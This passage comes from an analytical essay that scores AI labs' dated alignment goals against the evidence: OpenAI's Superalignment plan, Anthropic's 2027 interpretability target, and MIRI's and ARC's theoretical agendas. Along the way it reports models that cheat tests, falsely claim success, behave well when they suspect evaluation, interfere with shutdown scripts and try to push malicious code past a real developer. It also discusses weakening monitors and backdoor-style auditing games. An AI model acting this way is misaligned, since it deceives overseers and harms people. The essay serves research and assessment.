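The announcement didn't say what the core challenges were. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview published three weeks later, Leike said they were the general technical measures for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values, and that choosing the values was a separate question. He also confirmed that the automated researcher was only a means, so building one would not count as reaching the goal. The deadline was mid-2027.

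A footnote to the announcement comes closest to a criterion of success. Leike and Sutskever wrote that, to count as having solved the problem, they would also need evidence and arguments that persuaded machine-learning and safety researchers of their success. They didn't say how many people had to be convinced or what evidence would be enough, but they left the judgment to people outside OpenAI.

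Leike also gave Filan two earlier milestones. By mid-2025, the team should have a good sense of which techniques could align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026, it should have mostly finished building the researcher, if models were capable enough by then. If they weren't, the project would take longer, but superintelligence would also be further off. This exemption is reasonable, and Leike stated it in advance.

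### Handing the research to AI

Leike divided an alignment researcher's work into two parts. One is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding and running experiments, which he expected AI to become very good at anyway. The other includes deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what to do after finishing a paper. Superalignment's job was to automate this second part.

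He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If a is the automated share, and automated tasks take up no human time, the same people can produce

1 / (1 − a)

times as much research. That is 100 times as much at 99%, but only twice as much at 50%. Most of the gain comes from the last few percent, and checking the AI's work is likely to be among the tasks that remain. If checking alone takes 5% of the time people used to spend on the research, the multiplier can't exceed 20, whatever else they automate.

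Filan objected that such a system would need to be creative, good at planning and expert on misalignment, which might already make it dangerous, and that anyone who knew how to align it might have no hard problems left for it to solve. Leike replied that researchers could give it small, self-contained tasks, so it wouldn't need long-term goals. He added that it could be less capable than the best system OpenAI could build, because it wouldn't have to compete in a market. Filan pointed out that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike thought people could supply this context in the prompt and reward suggestions that looked good to them, without waiting years to see how the project turned out.

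Three years later, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worried about rewarding research that looks good to people. Their concern was that the plan could produce convincing research with errors nobody has noticed, leading people to deploy a dangerous system believing it is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, sets aside two other ways the plan could fail. The AI could sabotage the research, or people and AI together could fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

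They imagine each generation of AI helping to assess the safety of the next. Even if every experiment is sound, someone has to combine the results, which may share a weakness. Suppose that five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if half of that 10% comes from a single cause that defeats every test, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, the chance that all five miss it is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high.

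Human researchers make this mistake too, but the AISI group expects it to be harder to catch when AI makes it, because training on human approval leaves the errors that people overlook, and copies of one model share the same blind spots. The group cites results from impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models already make errors on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught these cases, so they are evidence that models tend to make such errors, but not that the errors go undetected.

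The group wants better ways to train AI on research that people are bad at judging. It doesn't estimate the probability of disaster or call for an end to automation. But its argument exposes a weakness in OpenAI's footnote, because persuading experts isn't enough if AI-written research can convince them of something false. A stronger criterion would also require developers to correctly predict how new models will behave in untested situations.

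### After the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just left, and the company reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. According to one source, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year.

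The six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Their account fits what Leike wrote publicly when he resigned, that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI could argue in its defence that it promised the compute for work on the problem, to which it expected many teams to contribute, and that under the last reading most of it was not yet due. But to use that defence now, the company would have to publish how much compute it has spent on aligning superintelligence.

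After Leike's resignation, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that the company needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. Altman and Brockman had declared a change of approach but left it unclear whether the four-year goal still stood.

OpenAI still describes the problem as unsolved. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, which "requires more technical work". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He added that researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how models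 generalize from their training, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI's main approach to checking alignment had been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, but this was becoming less dependable.

OpenAI kept its plan to automate research after the superalignment team disbanded. Pachocki lists building "an automated AI researcher", and working with it on alignment, as part of the first of OpenAI's three priorities. The 2023 plan was for an automated *alignment* researcher. The difference matters because, by Leike's division, an AI researcher could be excellent at the engineering but poor at deciding what alignment needs. Fortune (2026) reported that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers handed to agents. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful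 tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

Neither of these later OpenAI documents mentions the four-year goal, though the company has kept a version of the method it proposed for reaching that goal.

### Detecting most model problems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not give an error rate, list the problems or say which models the method had to work on.

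The essay also contains a longer-term forecast. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, so by some time between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much as doctors use MRI scans. He published this forecast alongside the 2027 goal, so an assessor can score both, though if Anthropic misses the 2027 goal, its defenders may say that the later date was the real one.

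We can't say that a method finds most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, but researchers can plant a problem in a model and ask others to find it, which they call an auditing game. Leike and Sutskever planned a similar test, in which they would deliberately train misaligned models and check that their techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

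Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blinded version in early 2025. They taught a language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors they had not trained it to exploit. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective or how Marks's group had trained it. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not find it.

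This was a success, because the teams had to find the problem without knowing what it was. But the experiment involved one model with one planted objective, so the success of three teams out of four can't tell us what share of problems auditors would find in general. The successful teams could also search training data that described the relevant errors. Amodei claimed only that some teams had used interpretability tools productively.

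Nanda replied to this line of thinking soon after Amodei's essay appeared. He had once believed that a deceptive AI would find it much harder to fake its internal processes than its words. He now expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to provide highly reliable protection against superintelligence, though he thought using both would help with less powerful systems.

Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" roughly means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Anthropic could reach its 2027 goal with much lower reliability and on much weaker models, so he could be right about superintelligence even if Anthropic succeeds. He later acknowledged that he had first framed his post as a reply to a stronger claim than Amodei had made, but the post is still a good argument against treating success in 2027 as the assurance many people want.

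### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well when it noticed a test, and this problem has grown since 2025. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, warned in May that this behaviour becomes harder to detect as models get more capable. An interpretability method that reliably detected it would be very useful.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

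The model was in fact being tested, and it could wonder about that without acting on it. The danger depends partly on how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If that happened 5% of the time, the thought would be 19 times as common in tests and could serve as a signal to behave well. The thought would barely distinguish a test from real work if it occurred in 90% of ordinary use.

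The institute also found that what models write is becoming less useful for monitoring them. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 2025 Nanda had considered reading the chain of thought more promising than interpretability. The 2026 results weaken the case for that view, but they don't make interpretability any more reliable.

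Anthropic now uses interpretability in its routine audits. For the system card of Mythos 5.2 (the document describing its tests), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appeared to influence something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The institute counted any case where the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, so its 96% and Anthropic's 43% measure different things.

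This is the best evidence that Anthropic is moving towards its goal, because its researchers are examining a real model's internals to look for a serious problem. But nobody can check the 43% against a known answer, and cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

An incident from July 2026 shows why that matters. During a cybersecurity test by the institute, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code past a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would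 harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. A method that reliably detects most model problems should be able to settle such a question.

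Anthropic's risk assessments have become more cautious. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

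### What would count

"By 2027" could mean before 1 January 2027, which is less than four weeks away, or before the end of that year. The first reading is more natural, but people often mean the second. An assessor could record a verdict on each date.

The other words could be interpreted even more loosely. If a model has 90 harmless bad habits and ten tendencies to deceive, a method that finds only the habits has detected "most" of its problems. "Reliably" could mean that a method finds a large share of the problems, however often it raises false alarms. Suppose ten out of 1,000 suspected problems are real, and a method catches 95% of the real ones but also flags 5% of the others. Only about one in six of its warnings will be correct. Anthropic could also broaden "interpretability" to include reading what a model writes, or report results from an old, small model.

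A good test would use 20 versions of a current frontier model, each with a different planted problem, mixed with versions that have none. The problems should include deception, and the auditors should not know which versions have problems. A second group of auditors would work without interpretability tools, to show how much the tools add. Finding 15 of the 20 would be good evidence for "most", since a method that finds half of all problems would do that well only about 2% of the time. "Reliably" would also require few false alarms and similar results in a second round. Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, so serious problems that kept emerging in models that had passed an interpretability audit would count against Anthropic. If nobody has run such a test by the end of 2027, Anthropic should not get credit for reaching the goal.

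OpenAI would meet its goal if, by July 2027, it had published a method for aligning systems much smarter than people, and most outside experts who examined the evidence accepted that the method would work. It would miss the goal if its chief scientist were still writing essays like Pachocki's. Neither an automated AI researcher nor a well-behaved current model relabelled as superintelligent would be enough. If another company solved the problem first, that would not be evidence that OpenAI's plan had worked.

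### A goal whose team has gone

OpenAI announced the four-year goal as a company, so dissolving the team did not cancel it. Leike told Filan that if the team missed the deadline, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". That duty now falls to OpenAI. The overall goal remains open until July 2027, but the parts of the plan can be scored separately.

| Part of the plan | Due | Position in December 2026 |
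|---|---|---|
| 20% of secured compute | Mid-2027 | Far less reached the team, according to Kahn; no public figure for the company |
| Know how to align the automated researcher | Mid-2025 | Apparently missed |
| Automated alignment researcher mostly finished | Mid-2026 | Missed, with a partial excuse |
| Core technical challenges solved | Mid-2027 | Open, but unlikely |

The excuse in the third row, Leike's exemption for models that weren't capable enough, can explain only part of the delay. Anthropic did judge in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers. But agents were already doing useful alignment experiments, including the weak-to-strong work described earlier, and OpenAI had closed the team two years before the milestone was due.

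None of this is strong evidence against the team's research ideas. If Kahn's sources are right, Superalignment's record should show that OpenAI broke its commitment and that the team never had the resources to test its approach properly.

The record should include a goal even if the team that set it has dissolved. Suppose ten teams set dated goals, five dissolve, and three of the other five succeed. An assessor who counts only the surviving teams will report a 60% success rate, even though people who relied on all ten saw only 30% of the goals met.

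## Theoretical agendas: agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge

Research that consists mostly of definitions, proofs and thought experiments seldom has a deadline or a score. The best-known alignment work of this kind comes from two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their researchers have predicted little that an experiment could contradict, so judging them by successful predictions tells us little. It is more useful to ask, as Lakatos did of Carnap, whether the problems they ended up working on still matter to the question they started with.

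### MIRI's list of problems

In December 2014, MIRI published its first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The agenda named three challenges: building an AI agent that reliably pursues its assigned goals, specifying goals that are good for humanity, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes.

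Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing could never provide enough confidence. One of their examples was an evolutionary search that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It turned part of the circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A much more capable system might find shortcuts that nobody would think to test for, so they wanted a formal account of the problem such a system should solve. The agenda covered six topics:

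1. World-models. How should an agent learn about a world that it is part of? If its goal is to make diamonds, how does it find diamonds in a model of the world that isn't built from atoms? The diamond question is an example of what they called ontology identification.
2. Decision theory. How should a program work out what would happen if it did something that, being a fixed program, it will not do?
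3. Logical uncertainty. How confident should an agent be about a mathematical fact that it hasn't had time to work out?
4. Vingean reflection. How can an agent judge a smarter successor, when it can't predict everything the successor will do?
5. Corrigibility. What would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without wanting to press the button itself or to prevent others from pressing it?
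6. Value learning. How can an agent learn what people care about?

The agenda promised only that solutions to these problems would "make it easier to develop aligned systems". It did not specify how much easier or when, so the agenda as a whole had no criterion of success, though mathematicians could hope to recognize solutions to some of the individual problems.

### One problem mostly solved

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who knows the machine's exact design may still not know which chute the ball will fall into, because working it out would take too long. Any AI system that makes complicated plans will often be in this position. In 2014 nobody knew which properties a good method of assigning probabilities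 in such cases should have, or which were possible.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only limited losses.

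For example, suppose that every day the reasoner prices a new statement of the form "the nth decimal digit of π is 7", where the digit is always too far along for it to calculate in time. It sets the price at 20 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells it one share a day receives 20 cents and eventually pays out 10 cents on average. The trader's profits grow without limit, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. A logical inductor's price would have to approach 10 cents. It must likewise learn any pattern that a fast trader could exploit, often long before it can check the individual statements.

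Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that logical inductors develop accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, and trust in their own reasoning, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This is relevant to the fourth topic as well as the third, because an agent that can't trust its own reasoning is unlikely to trust a successor that reasons similarly.

However, the definition restricts a reasoner's behavior only in the long run. A reasoner could quote absurd prices for the first billion days and still qualify, because traders can make only a finite profit in that time. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the result "an interesting hint" about how real AI systems might reason, and said it was not a full answer. That seems about right, since Garrabrant's group largely established which properties are possible, but nobody appears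 to have used the result to make an AI system safer.

### MIRI's verdicts on itself

MIRI has often changed direction and has usually said so. In July 2016 it announced in *New paper* (2016) that it would spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, on machine learning. It named the 2014 agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish the two. In 2017 it began another line of work, which Soares outlined in 2018. MIRI's researchers would write software to test their intuitions. They also hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent (the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train neural networks) that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. MIRI withheld the technical details for fear of speeding up dangerous AI.

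Soares presented this as a new approach to the same problem. He thought both lines of work aimed at "deconfusion", or making it possible to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a student today. This is a fair description of the 2014 agenda, which had also promised conceptual tools instead of finished designs. But deconfusion is much harder to assess than a theorem, because anyone with the training can check a proof about logical inductors, while people who feel less confused may be wrong. Soares conceded that, for the time being, the case for the new work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

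MIRI's researchers made yearly predictions about how much progress they would make in each area, as in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Outsiders could compare these predictions with MIRI's published results, but not with the results it kept private.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Two years earlier, he had written that none of them expected the research to die soon. By 2020, he wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the domain was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

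Few organisations would publish such a sentence about their main project, especially if they depend on donors. But secrecy made the admission much less useful. Outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is correct, so someone with the same idea might spend years repeating the mistake. The admission was not about the 2014 agenda, which MIRI's researchers were still pursuing. In the same update, MIRI highlighted new work on how to divide a situation into an agent and its environment, and on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider.

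In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". In June the agent foundations team left to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence.

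MIRI declared this change and made it for one of Laudan's reasons, that it no longer thought the aim was reachable in the time available. It announced the bad news as prominently as it had ever announced the research. One commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was still surprised that an organisation that wants a pause in AI development would stop supporting research to do during it. The commenter argued that a pause is valuable because people can use the extra time. MIRI said it had considered other arrangements, such as hosting the team as an independent group with restricted funding, before deciding to part ways.

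Bourgon also wrote that MIRI's goal had always been to ensure that the long-term future goes well. He acknowledged that the founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed it would be more moral than people. We can't use a goal this broad to judge whether a particular agenda worked, since it covers both racing to build superintelligence and trying to stop it. The 2014 document is a better guide for that.

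### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, who had worked on amplification and debate, later founded ARC. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published that December, set out ARC's main research problem. It describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good to them.

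Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Suppose one of them lets a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. The footage looks perfect, but the predictor must have represented the trick somewhere in its calculations, or it couldn't have predicted what the screen would show. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to train the system to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

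The obvious approach is to add a component that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers are identical as long as people are right and differ only when the footage fools people, which is when people need an honest reporter.

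Better supervision doesn't obviously solve this. Christiano and colleagues concluded that ELK would still be unsolved even if debate and amplification worked as well as anyone could hope. The predictor might have learned something that people, even with AI assistance, could not understand using a similar amount of computing power.

### A proposal must survive every counterexample

ARC's researchers approach the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker looks for a case in which it would fail. The case can be unlikely, as long as it is possible and the model in it understands the question but gives a clearly wrong answer that it knows is wrong. If the breaker finds such a case, the builder has to start again.

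In one round, the builder suggests penalizing complicated reporters. The penalty should favour the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason. The breaker then supposes that the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms. A dictionary that translates patterns of atoms into "there are two people in the room" might be larger than a model of human reasoning, and the penalty would then favour the wrong reporter.

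In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC said it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of so far, and offered outsiders prizes for new ones. Some people proposed experiments to find out whether anyone had tampered with the camera. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* answers that someone could also have tampered with the sensors that record the experiment or the equipment used to carry it out.

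The rule has a great advantage over measures such as reconstruction error, because a single counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, however well it does on average. Christiano and colleagues also said in advance that only straightforward questions with clear answers would count, so they can't later dismiss a counterexample by calling the question unfair.

A proposal's success is harder to interpret than its failure. A proposal succeeds when Christiano and colleagues can't think of a counterexample, which might mean that none exists or that they have run out of ideas. They therefore planned to treat success as enough to start testing a method in practice. Rejecting proposals over counterexamples may also rule out methods that would work on every system anyone will build. The researchers accepted this because they feared that methods suited to human-level AI would fail soon afterwards,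 leaving too little time to develop new ones.

ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would be much closer to solving ELK, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. This wasn't a demanding forecast, since almost any good year of work would achieve the second. ARC still hasn't announced a strategy that survives the builder-breaker game.

### From the diamond to random networks

ARC next tried looking at the reasons for a prediction. Normally the model predicts that a diamond will be visible because there is a diamond in the room. If researchers had an explanation that covered the normal cases, they could flag any case where the model made that prediction for some other reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection and introduced it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the same vault example.

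A computer can apply this idea only if someone defines what an explanation is. Formal proofs about large neural networks are probably infeasible, so ARC studies heuristic arguments, which estimate the result of a calculation from plausible assumptions, typically that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them.

Such arguments could help estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Running the model until a catastrophe occurred would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. Someone who understood the three conditions could instead estimate the probability of each from about three million attempts, or nine million in total, and multiply the results. But the estimate is reliable only if the explanation behind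 it is correct. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

In 2025 ARC proposed the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any type of network, researchers can find a method that estimates average behaviour from the weights, without test runs, and does at least as well as sampling. The method only has to do this on average over networks with random weights. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with an example from number theory. Every whole number up to 2³⁰ is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their values add up to 40. Sampling assumes the remaining numbers are similar and gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's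 kind of estimate starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's value is unrelated to another's, so the numbers already checked provide no information about the rest. It gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero.

The sampler's mistake matters for safety because a deceptive model may behave well on everything its testers see and badly elsewhere. Winer admits that an estimate like his could also be badly wrong if its starting assumptions are false. ARC is betting that some structure always explains such errors, and that researchers can find it and add it to the estimate.

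ARC's best result so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. It tracks the mean, variance and more detailed statistics of the activity from one layer to the next, and for typical random weights it estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms. The contest gives outsiders a score to try to beat, which ARC never had for ELK.

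Winer, speaking only for himself, also explains how this is supposed to lead back to safe AI. Researchers would watch a network as it trains, record each new piece of structure, and use the record to improve the estimate. They would then estimate how often the finished model would do something catastrophic, and train it until that estimate was low enough. They would need to watch training because, according to many cryptographers, someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could learn how it works from the final code.

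ARC hasn't worked out most of this plan yet. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem about recording structure, and has spent very little time on real-world data or on what to align a model to. He can't "even begin to articulate" how anomaly detection would work, and ARC has mostly put it aside.

### Which problems still matter

Some problems on MIRI's list have held up better than others by Lakatos's standard. Corrigibility has held up best. The problem was hypothetical when Soares and Fallenstein wrote about shutdown buttons in 2014, but companies have since had to deal with models that interfere with shutdown scripts. Ontology identification has also held up well. Christiano and colleagues gave the same name to a central difficulty of ELK, and their example also involved finding a diamond in an unfamiliar model of the world. If two groups with different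 methods run into the same problem, it probably isn't a product of either method, though these groups weren't fully independent because Christiano had worked on some of MIRI's topics.

The weakest case is a problem that MIRI calls the Löbian obstacle. An agent that relies on formal proof can't prove that a successor with the same rules of proof is trustworthy, because of a limit on proof that Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that this might look like an artefact of formal logic, but replied that similar obstacles appear in some theories of probability. However, companies don't build AI systems that decide whether to trust their successors by proving theorems, and unless somebody does, the problem matters mainly to people who have chosen MIRI's approach.

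In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one participant asked how MIRI could tell that its successful projects had achieved their goals. MIRI employee Duncan Sabien gave a personal opinion that the agent foundations work had been "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That influence is an achievement, but it isn't what the 2014 agenda promised. Sabien also said that a later research push had produced "(essentially) nothing".

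ARC's sub-problems also vary in how far they have moved from the original vault problem. One is to estimate how often a model will fail in ways too rare for tests to reveal, which many people outside ARC would like to know. Another is to estimate the average output of a network with random weights, which hardly anyone outside ARC needs to know because nobody deploys such a network. The random-network problem is ARC's closest equivalent to Carnap's coloured balls. It is a sensible place to start, since a method that fails on random networks is unlikely to succeed on trained ones, but researchers could easily spend years on it.

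Anomaly detection, which ARC has set aside, is the sub-problem that most directly addresses the original question. Winer notes that it might distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone hacked the cameras. ARC can reasonably argue that nobody can check whether a model is acting for unusual reasons without first being able to explain its usual ones. Winer also describes another route to the original goal. If the risk estimate includes every fact the model learned in training, a plan that exploits a fact unknown to humans should still raise the estimated risk. ARC has openly postponed its 2021 goal, and I would not call the shift degenerating yet.

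### Should theory come first?

Critics have long complained that this kind of work has too little contact with real systems. An early reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before building advanced AI, and thought that even a primitive prototype would be immensely valuable. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalled that ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. Other researchers have since run a few such experiments, training language models to give wrong answers in certain contexts and looking for the right answers inside them.

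Soares and Fallenstein had already responded to such doubts with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon's description of searching a tree of moves showed what Poe had missed. The description didn't produce a strong program by itself, but without it, confidence in any practical method would have been hard to justify. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, but argued that this is too dangerous when mistakes could cost lives.

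The success of neural networks doesn't refute this, because Soares and Fallenstein had warned that people might build powerful AI without understanding how to make it safe. But the comparison with Shannon overstates how useful MIRI's work has been. Programmers soon built directly on Shannon's work. The companies that now lead in AI train their models by gradient descent, and few of MIRI's results help them understand the models this produces.

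Christiano makes a more modest argument for theory, treating it as a backup that doesn't have to come first. He returned to lead ARC in 2026 after a period working on AI safety for the US government. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, people might have only months or a few chaotic years to find something better, so it makes sense for a few of them to start now. He thinks most alignment work should be about scientific understanding, which he says he underrated in 2016.

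Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding these explanations will be practical. He adds that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months. He describes what success would involve, including automatic explanations of trained models that work on real-world data, but not which result would convince him that the approach had failed. Winer comes closer to naming such a result, writing that a continued lack of good toy examples of learned structure would be "a huge red flag". It would be fair to ask by the end of 2027 whether ARC has beaten sampling on a network trained for a task.

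## The word "alignment", and the dispute over what was said to be hard

MIRI's researchers spent years warning that it would be very hard to give an AI system the right goals. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. That October, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this undercut part of the warning, and that people at MIRI were now describing their old position as narrower than it had been. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, whose writings he had quoted, replied that he had misunderstood them. Many of the old texts are public, so readers can check what MIRI originally claimed.

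### Understanding, specifying and caring

Barnett argued that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard, that GPT-4 came close to achieving it, and that MIRI's staff should therefore become more optimistic. He used "value identification" to mean getting a function that people can consult for a rating of how good or bad an outcome is, about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. He stated at the top of his post that he was not accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values. He agreed that getting an AI to care about the function's ratings was a separate problem, and did not claim that anyone had solved it.

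In the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that the difficulty was in shaping what it wants. He compared good predictions of human values to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but aren't the main problem.

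Bensinger explained why wants might be harder to instil than knowledge. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, so training will tend to correct those beliefs. In Bensinger's phrase, reality "bites back". But suppose developers want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, and it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds will help it do that, it will behave just like the AI they wanted, so training won't favour one over the other. A commenter objected that developers decide what to reward, so they can make reality bite back against bad behaviour too. This works for bad behaviour that shows up in training, but the AI in Bensinger's example behaves well there.

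### What the old texts say

The most disputed text is Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), about a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome you specify more likely. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so you show it her photograph and tell it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

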